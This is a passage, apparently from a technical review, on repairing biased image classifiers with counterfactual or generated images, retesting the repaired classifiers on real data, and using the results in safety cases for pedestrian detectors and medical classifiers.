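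The developer also has to choose the best classifier from all the rounds. Ordinary validation images often have the same bias as the training images, so accuracy on them can favour a biased classifier. CFKD instead ranks the classifiers by the share of altered validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has really changed. A classifier that changes its answer only when the mouth changes would score close to 100%.

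Bender and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. In the first four, they used 1,000 images and set the correlation between the class and an irrelevant property to 0.96. If the class and the property each divide the images evenly, they match in 98% of them. The fifth dataset comes from a real laboratory task, sorting 1,507 images of follicles in rat ovaries into "primordial" and "growing". The cell layers define the stage, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. A rule based on size alone would be right for 82% of the images and wrong for every small growing follicle and every large primordial one.

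To expose such rules, the researchers divided each dataset into four groups, one for each combination of class and irrelevant property, and averaged the four accuracies. The size rule would score 50% on this measure.

| Task (irrelevant property) | Before | After CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
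| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Cancer cells (hospital) | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Follicle stage (size) | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

These are large improvements, especially since the other methods received correct labels for the irrelevant property and CFKD did not. However, an average over four groups doesn't show how much the weakest group improved or whether a strong one got worse.

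The results also depend on a very good teacher. Most of the tests used an "oracle", a second classifier trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such data could often train on them directly. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but only in a test on the simple squares. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the benefit depends on the teacher's judgements, not just the extra images.

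The search method also affects how well the repair works. On the cancer images, one alternative search left the average group accuracy at 55.3%, and two others lowered it to 50.8% and 48.4%. The search that worked takes about 50 seconds per image, or 14 hours for 1,000 images. On the squares, the much faster generator of Bender and Morik closed between 76% and 83% of the gap between the original accuracy and 100%, while the slower search closed 89%.

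### From a discovered slice to a repair

*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates both finding a weak slice and repairing it. It uses AI models to propose properties and label the images with them, then selects values, such as "pink" or "fabric", that are rare and on which the classifier's accuracy is below average. An image generator redraws training images with the rare value while following the original outlines, and a vision-language model discards pictures that lack the new property or no longer fit their class label. The method then retrains the classifier on the real and generated images together.

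In one test, the researchers added just 100 generated images to 10,400 real ones from ten ImageNet classes.

| Validation images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric texture | 65.85% | 75.61% |
| Pink objects | 69.90% | 74.76% |
| All images | 71.81% | 74.08% |

Accuracy on objects in front of rocks, which the repair did not target, stayed the same. However, most of the gains seem to have come from outside the two targeted slices, contrary to Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the gains are concentrated there. The percentages for pink objects fit a slice of 103 images, with correct answers rising from 72 to 77. Those for fabric fit a gain of 4, 8 or 12 correct answers. The classifier gained 59 correct answers over all 2,600 validation images, so at least 42 of them came from images outside the two slices.

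Some of this gain may be luck, because two networks trained on the same images make somewhat different errors if they start from different random weights. For the pink objects, the strongest possible evidence would be five changed answers, all improvements, but five changes would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time.

The researchers also used the same validation images to find the weak slices and to measure the repair, so the winner's curse may have inflated the measured gains on those slices. Training several networks without the generated images would show how large that inflation is.

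The number of rare weak slices fell from 13 to 7, but the count doesn't show whether any of the seven are new. Another experiment gives a reason to check. People with yellow hair were a confirmed weakness of a CLIP classifier that recognises lipstick, and adding pictures of them raised accuracy on that slice by 5.14 points. Adding pictures of people with red hair, which was not a weakness, lowered accuracy on that slice by 0.81 points.

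### Training on generated X-rays

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, September 2026) shows why a retest needs real images. The researchers trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. In the most biased training set, effusion appeared in 81% of the X-rays taken from back to front and 0.6% of those taken from front to back, so the classifier could use the view as a substitute for the disease. To repair this, the researchers added generated versions of the X-rays with the view switched. They compared this with duplicating real X-rays that had the rare combinations of view and disease, a simple form of reweighting.

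| Measure | No repair | Duplicated images | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that change when the view is switched | 59.3% | 46.8% | 11.5% |
| AUC on generated X-rays | 0.531 | 0.581 | 0.683 |
| AUC on real X-rays | 0.703 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Difference in AUC between the real views | 0.084 | 0.030 | 0.071 |

The counterfactual repair looks very successful on the generated X-rays, where the classifier has mostly stopped reacting to changes of view. But on real X-rays the AUC barely changed, so the classifier is hardly better at finding effusions in real patients, and duplication did at least as well.

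Xing and colleagues used one version of their generator for the training images and another for the retest, so that the classifier could not pass merely by learning one generator's artifacts. This is sensible, but the two versions share a design and may share faults. The paper's main text and appendix also differ on which version made the training images.

Generated images cannot supply information that the generator never had. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, made effusion correlate with patients' sex in the training data and trained their generators on the same data. The best counterfactual images raised the classifier's AUC from 0.818 to 0.843 when the two matched in 95% of cases, but only from 0.503 to 0.527 when they always matched. If every woman in the data has an effusion and no man does, the data cannot show which differences in the images come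 from the disease and which from sex. CFKD still worked with a perfect correlation on the squares and the smiling faces, presumably because its teacher could distinguish the correlated features.

### When the weakness moves

A repair can also create or strengthen another false association. One of Ibrahim and colleagues' generators linked age and effusion in both directions, so editing an X-ray to look healthy also tended to make the patient look younger. On X-rays from another hospital, the AUC gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.087 without generated images and 0.077 with counterfactuals from this generator. A generator that changed age only when its causal model required it reduced the gap to 0.067. That advantage depends on a correct causal model. When the researchers reversed the causal arrows in a test with coloured digits, the causal generator did no better than the worse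 of the two simpler generators.

The repair in *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) overcorrected the weakness. Existing X-ray classifiers tended to report several diseases when only one was present, so the researchers trained a new one partly on X-rays to which they had added a single disease. For five of six diseases, its AUC on outside data was 1% to 11% higher than that of an existing classifier trained on real X-rays. But it tended to underestimate one disease when another was present. Cooke and colleagues suggest also training on X-rays with several added diseases.

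### Learning the generator's traces

Balancing a training set with generated images can still leave a bias in place. Suppose 950 of 1,000 photographed land birds are on land and 950 of 1,000 photographed water birds are on water. A developer adds 900 generated images of land birds on water and 900 of water birds on land, so each background now has equal numbers of both kinds of bird. But every generated image with a water background shows a land bird, while 95% of the photographs with a water background show a water bird. A network that can distinguish generated images from photographs can learn a separate rule for each and remain biased on photographs.

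Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that no mixture of biased real images and generated ones can remove this problem entirely, because adding generated images doesn't change the bias among the real ones. They instead train first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real images, so that the network never sees both sources in the same stage. They tested this on images of dogs and birds, where the worst group is the combination of class and background with the lowest accuracy.

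| Training | Worst group, real | Average of groups, real | Worst group, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | 68.1% | not reported |
| Real plus a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 76.8% | 80.7% |
| Generated images, then real ones | 72.6% | 83.4% | 89.2% |

A developer who retested the second classifier only on generated pictures would have estimated its worst-group accuracy at 80.7%, but on photographs it was 48.9%.

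### Retesting the repaired classifier

The retest should show whether the repair works on real images and whether it has damaged anything else:

1. Before retraining, set aside real photographs of the weak slice that played no part in finding the weakness or making the repair images. Keep all images of the same scene or patient on one side of this split. Also list the slices on which the classifier did well and the largest increase in errors that would be acceptable on each.
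2. Train several classifiers with the repair images and several without them, from different random starting points. The difference between the two sets shows what the repair images contributed.
3. Run the old and new classifiers on the same fresh photographs and compare their answers pair by pair.
4. Repeat the counterfactual test with a generator of a different design, including a reconstruction control. If the classifier improves only on images from the first generator, it has probably learned that generator's traces.
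5. Test the slices that were sound before. Include the opposite of the repaired condition, such as people without hats, and combinations of conditions.
6. If the classifier fails, return to the data or the requirements, and collect new photographs for the next retest. The old ones have now influenced development.

Hodge and colleagues add that independent testers should verify the model.

Suppose the old classifier misclassifies 60 of 200 fresh photographs of people in hats. The new one corrects 40 of these errors and makes 5 new ones, so the error rate falls from 30% to 12.5%. The improvement is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 24. The repair clearly helped, but the error rate on this slice is still far above the 2% average, so the weakness remains.

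The sound slices need enough images too. Suppose the developer would accept an increase of at most 3 percentage points in the error rate on people without hats. On 400 photographs, the new classifier makes 14 new errors and corrects 10 old ones. The increase is 1 point and not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 3.4 points, so the test hasn't ruled out an increase above the limit. With the same proportions in 1,600 photographs, the interval would run from about −0.2 to 2.2 points, which is within the limit.

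## Using the findings in a safety case

A developer who has repaired and retested a classifier must still convince others, such as a regulator or a carmaker's safety board, that the system containing it is safe enough. Developers in safety-critical industries usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. People now also write them for healthcare, high-rise buildings and machine-learning systems in cars. Developers start a safety case early and update it until the system goes out of service.

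### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the classifier misses at most 5% of pedestrians in clear daylight". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument might be that the test used a random sample of the pedestrians the vehicle meets, so the result should hold in use. Large claims are split into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

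A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or the evidence or reasoning behind it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in current winds. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. They found that many published defeaters are too vague to be useful and amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard card that records which claim the defeater affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, how the developer responded and what risk remains. Rejected defeaters also stay on record, so that a reviewer can check why they were rejected.

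Counterfactual tests are a good source of specific defeaters. A defeater such as "fog makes the classifier miss people it otherwise detects" is more useful to a developer than "the classifier may fail in bad weather" because it specifies a condition that someone can test.

### A fragment for a pedestrian classifier

Suppose a company wants to run a slow driverless shuttle in a town. A classifier labels each crop from the shuttle's camera images as showing a pedestrian or not. The company makes a separate claim for each operating condition, as Shahbeigi and colleagues recommend, so that a good result in sunshine cannot make up for a bad one in fog.

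The company also has to define fog in a way that people can measure on the street. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for an automated parking system by dividing fog into five bands of visibility. The shuttle company uses the middle band, from 244 to 805 metres.

| Label | Element | Content |
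|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hazard | The shuttle hits a pedestrian because the classifier missed them |
| R1 | Requirement | Within 40 metres, the classifier misses at most 5% of pedestrians in each listed condition |
| C1 | Claim | The classifier meets R1 in clear daylight |
| E1 | Evidence for C1 | 30 misses in a random sample of 1,000 pedestrians from test drives (3%) |
| C2 | Claim | The classifier meets R1 in daytime fog with 244 to 805 metres of visibility |
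| D1 | Defeater of C2 | Fog may hide people whose clothes resemble the background |
| E2 | Counterfactual test | With fog added to 600 clear photographs, 48 answers go from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right |
| E3 | Real photographs | 52 misses on 400 pedestrians in real fog (13%) |
| A1 | Response | Retrain with more photographs of real fog, and stop the service when visibility falls below 244 metres |
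| E4 | Retest | 48 misses on 1,500 other pedestrians in real fog (3.2%), and 31 on 1,000 new ones in clear daylight (3.1%) |
| D2 | Open defeater | All the fog photographs come from one autumn |
| D3 | Open defeater | The visibility sensor may overestimate how far the camera can see |

In the counterfactual test (E2), fog lowers the classifier's accuracy by 7 percentage points (95% interval about 4.7 to 9.3). Added to the 3% miss rate in clear weather, this drop suggests a miss rate of about 10% in fog, twice the limit. That is a strong reason to doubt C2 but does not refute it, because the editor's fog may differ from real fog. The real photographs (E3) do refute C2, since the interval for their miss rate, about 10% to 17%, is entirely above the limit. The edited images therefore revealed a real weakness but understated its size.

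After the repair, the interval in fog is about 2.4% to 4.2%, and the company can make claim C2 again for the new classifier. E1 describes the old classifier, so the 31 misses in the retest replace it.

Up to about 4% of pedestrians may still go undetected in any one image, and the company has to explain in the safety case why that is acceptable. It might argue that the camera takes several images before the shuttle reaches anyone. However, misses in those images are not independent, because someone in a pale coat in fog is hard to see in all of them. The chance of missing the same person in five images in a row is therefore higher than the roughly one in ten million that a 4% miss rate would give if misses were independent. The step from R1 to H1 needs its own evidence, such as tests on whole approaches to a pedestrian instead of single images.

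### Three ways to use a finding

In the fragment, the fog test helps to refute a claim. The developer also needs real photographs, a check that the person is still visible in them, and an estimate of how often the shuttle will meet such fog, which affects how urgent the repair is. The likely misuse is to rewrite the claim to fit the failure. For example, the company could raise the limit for fog from 5% to 15% after seeing the result, or delete fog from the list of conditions. Removing a condition is legitimate if the shuttle really stops operating in it, but not if only the document changes.

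A finding can also support a limited claim that a named property does not degrade performance. Suppose the company adds backpacks to 600 photographed pedestrians, and 9 answers go from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The miss rate rises by 0.5 points, with an interval from about −0.8 to 1.8. If the company had decided beforehand that an increase of less than 2 points was acceptable, this supports the claim that backpacks like these do not matter much on photographs like these. The claim also needs three other kinds of evidence:

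- The backpacks are visible in the edited images.
- The same procedure detects a weakness that someone has planted in a classifier on purpose. Otherwise, the test may simply be unable to find anything.
- Real pedestrians with backpacks give a similar result.

Writing that the classifier "passed 600 counterfactual tests" is misleading if readers are left to take this as proof of reliability. The result does not show how often the classifier fails on the street, and it provides no information about fog. A change that is not statistically significant also does not prove that backpacks have no effect.

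Third, a record of counterfactual tests can help show that the developer searched for hazards systematically. The developer would have to list every property it considered, where that list came from, every test it ran (including those that found nothing), how many images it discarded and which conditions it never tested. Results on planted weaknesses also matter, because even a systematic search can miss most weak slices, as Domino did.

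A long list of tests can look systematic when it isn't. Two hundred tests of coat colours would miss the fog problem that a single fog test found. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer omits, misclassifies or selectively includes defeaters to make a case look robust. They acknowledge that their cards do not prevent this. Letting an independent reviewer choose some of the properties to test would make defeater hacking harder.

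### What AMLAS asks for

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the University of York's guide to safety cases for machine-learning components. It divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template argument that the developer fills in. AMLAS is not binding, but it uses "shall" for the steps that a developer who adopts it must take.

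AMLAS addresses subgroups mainly through the data. It recommends that developers consider balance across features such as gender, race and environmental conditions, as well as across classes. Its example is a model for predicting acute kidney failure that was reported to be very accurate, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. Verification results must also cover the relevant conditions and their combinations. There are 16,856 combinations for a classifier with 43 kinds of road sign, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 levels of occlusion. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most developers cannot cover every combination, and ask them to identify the gaps and explain why these are acceptable.

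The guide allows simulated and altered images when real ones are too dangerous or expensive to collect. The developer has to record the simulator's settings, justify treating the simulated conditions as realistic, and show that the remaining differences from reality do not affect safety. The simulator may also need its own approval. For altered medical scans, the guide suggests that an expert clinician review a random sample. It also says that driving scenes made by an image generator can serve as verification evidence, for example, if the developer reports the scenarios, the model's results and the correct answers.

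Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that verification requires data the model's developers have never seen, and that the people who collect these data should try to test the model "to breaking point". The data need not be balanced or complete, and should contain more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases. Counterfactual images fit this description well. But the error rate on such a test set is not the error rate in use, so the safety case must distinguish them.

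Their worked example, a detector for road signs, also shows how a robustness result can be hard to interpret. An illustrative graph shows the detector meeting its requirement until the strength of artificial fog exceeds 0.5. Paterson and colleagues write that the developer may argue the detector is robust enough if normal fog stays below that level. The developer would first have to find out what visibility in metres corresponds to 0.5. The 2021 guide similarly notes that mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes provide little evidence about performance in rain.

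### ISO documents and legal requirements

Two ISO documents are especially relevant to road vehicles. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design is not good enough for the situation. A typical example is a working camera and a correctly installed classifier that miss people in fog. A systematic weakness in a classifier is therefore within the standard's scope.

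ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe it as a guide to AI risks such as poor performance in scenarios missing from the training data. They consider existing standards too general to apply directly, and translate the dataset properties that ISO/PAS 8800 expects into measurable requirements. Both ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

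Gannamaneni and colleagues cite 2023 publications on aviation and rail that, like ISO/PAS 8800, emphasise complete, high-quality data, usually judged against an operational design domain. The aviation publication is guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, and the rail publication is research. Neither replaces the binding approval rules for aircraft and trains. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that weak slices are most useful in a safety case when they match the conditions in the design domain, because safety experts can then see which claim a slice affects and developers know what data to collect.

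The law in both the EU and the United States requires evidence that medical devices are safe before they are sold, but advice on how to provide that evidence is often not legally binding. For example, in January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance that recommends, but does not require, that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance for subgroups of patients.

The EU AI Act is binding, and its duties take effect in stages. As adopted in 2024, it requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must state how well the system performs for specific groups. Developers must also consider alternatives such as synthetic data before they use sensitive personal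 data to detect bias. This is a privacy rule and doesn't settle whether synthetic images can prove safety. Most of these duties don't apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, because the Act leaves those products to separate EU safety laws. The Act therefore affects the maker of a chest X-ray classifier more directly than the maker of a pedestrian detector for cars.

Developers who followed all this guidance would still have work to do. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) describes gaps they need to close before the assurance of AI-based systems is comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems.

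### A published case and its weak slices

Few safety cases for vision components are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an unusually complete one, for a system that automatically brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian on a country road. The developers followed AMLAS and the process in ISO 21448, and released the software and data.

The safety case for the pedestrian braking system covers two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a person, which the driver can't prevent. The requirements include a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres and false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. The original requirements also included a filter that rejects objects unlike the training data. In the final tests, the detector alone produced false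 detections in 0.21% of images, which exceeded the limit. With the filter, the rate was 0.015%, which met it.

An independent team tested the detector on 202,712 images of pedestrians and reported results for several slices. The miss rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Slice | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
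| Men | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Women | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Children | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Partly outside the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |

The developers examined the children most closely. Nearly all of the children the system missed were more than 80 metres away, outside the operational design domain. Within 80 metres, it found 99.4% of them, which is a strong result because the developers had kept children out of the data they used to build the model. The developers also recorded pedestrians partly outside the picture as a known weakness, and said they expected this result. But they did not check this slice against the 7% limit, and its miss rate is about three times that limit. This doesn't prove that the system breaks the requirement, because some of these people may not have been in the car's path. However, the slice has only 1,031 images, too few to affect the average that the requirement uses.

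The filter added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them (92%) were men. If the test set has about as many men as women at that distance, the complete system misses roughly 9% of men within 50 metres, which is above the limit. The system still passes because its miss rate over all pedestrians is just over 3%. The developers' log of known errors has no entry about men. The filter also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so if it rejects a man by mistake, the system continues to miss him as he gets closer.

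The simulator offers only a few outfits, such as "male business" and "male worker", so the filter may be reacting to one man's clothes rather than to men in general. A counterfactual test could check this by rendering the same scene with the outfits exchanged. In system tests of 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, the car braked every time but still hit the pedestrian in two, where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. These results are reassuring, but the scenarios are too few to rule out a miss rate of 9%.

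Other published safety cases have fewer places for evidence about slices. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a case for SimLingo, which drives a simulated car using a camera and instructions in ordinary language. One goal in the case is that the system processes camera information properly, but the argument about instructions divides the task by manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or reversing. A weakness in detecting people in dark clothes would affect most of those manoeuvres, so it would fit better under the camera goal, with a claim for each visual condition. Yu and colleagues also list earlier cases for detecting pedestrians at crossings and for predicting the paths of other road users.

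### Spending test effort on risky slices with RISC

A safety case can also have the opposite problem, in which the risky conditions are on the list but hardly appear in the test images. Hüger proposed a protocol for this, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (August 2026). Teams can use it to choose which images to examine when they cannot examine them all.

A language model first suggests risky conditions, and engineers review them. Each condition gets a weight that rises with how severe a miss would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard people are to detect in it, and how likely users are to overtrust the system. A picture's score is the sum of the weights of its conditions, and the team examines the pictures with the highest scores. In Hüger's test, the weights were 0.23 for pedestrians near vehicles, 0.19 for night, 0.15 for small or distant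 pedestrians, 0.11 for glare, 0.08 for crowds and 0.05 for blur.

Hüger applied this to 1,000 real street photographs and a small pedestrian detector, choosing 200 photographs in different ways. The main measure was the share of chosen photographs that belong to a risky slice and contain at least one pedestrian the detector missed. This share was 34.0% for random choice, 35.0% for a simple rule of thumb and 98.5% for RISC.

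Most of this gain comes from how the measure works. Only 366 of the 1,000 photographs belonged to any risky slice, so a random choice would be expected to score at most about 37%, even if the detector missed someone in every picture. The random choice scored 34.0%, which implies that roughly 93% of its pictures from risky slices contained a miss. Drawing 200 pictures at random from those 366 would therefore have scored about 93%, and the weights added only a few points. Hüger notes that the measure depends on the risk slices and does not measure general performance.

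The detector also missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the pictures that RISC chose (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). One likely reason is that the slices for small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles rely on the same detector's output. If the detector detects nobody in a picture, the picture can't enter those slices, so some of the detector's worst failures get a low score. Labels from a different model or from people would avoid this.

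The most useful part of RISC for a safety case is its rule that a team publishes the result for each slice and states where there is little evidence. Only two of the 1,000 photographs were taken at night and three had glare. RISC selected none with glare, because pictures of common conditions with higher weights filled all the places. Hüger reports both night and glare as insufficiently covered. A developer could use a list of such conditions to decide which photographs to take next and which counterfactual images to generate in the meantime.

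### Whether generated images should count as evidence

The best argument for accepting generated images is that some claims would otherwise have no test evidence. Hawkins and colleagues mention a young child crossing in front of a fast car, which matters for safety but which nobody can stage to collect data. Abbaspour and colleagues add that synthetic data can supply many rare and hazardous scenes at lower cost. Edited images can also isolate a cause, which is often impossible with photographs taken in different weather.

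The main objection is that a result on generated images may not hold for real ones. The error rates for flies and crayfish, for example, did not. Gannamaneni and colleagues search existing photographs for weaknesses partly because image generators can introduce biases. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because they want the classifier to pass and usually choose the generator, its settings and the filter that discards bad images.

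AMLAS addresses this objection by requiring developers to show that the differences between generated and real images do not matter. The most direct way to show this is to test the classifier on real images of the same condition, but a developer who had enough of those would not need the generated ones. Developers can instead check the generator on a similar condition for which real images exist. This is risky because a generator whose snow images predict how the classifier performs in real snow may still produce fog images that do not predict how it performs in real fog.

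The standard of proof can reasonably depend on how a result is used. A failure on generated images should be enough to raise a defeater, since a false alarm at worst wastes some work. A success should support a claim only if it has been checked on real images from the same condition, and the safety case should identify which images were generated. Where no real images can exist, as with the child in front of the car, the safety argument should not depend on the classifier alone. The developer can lower the car's speed where children are likely to be, or add a radar that triggers the brakes whether or not the classifier recognises a person.
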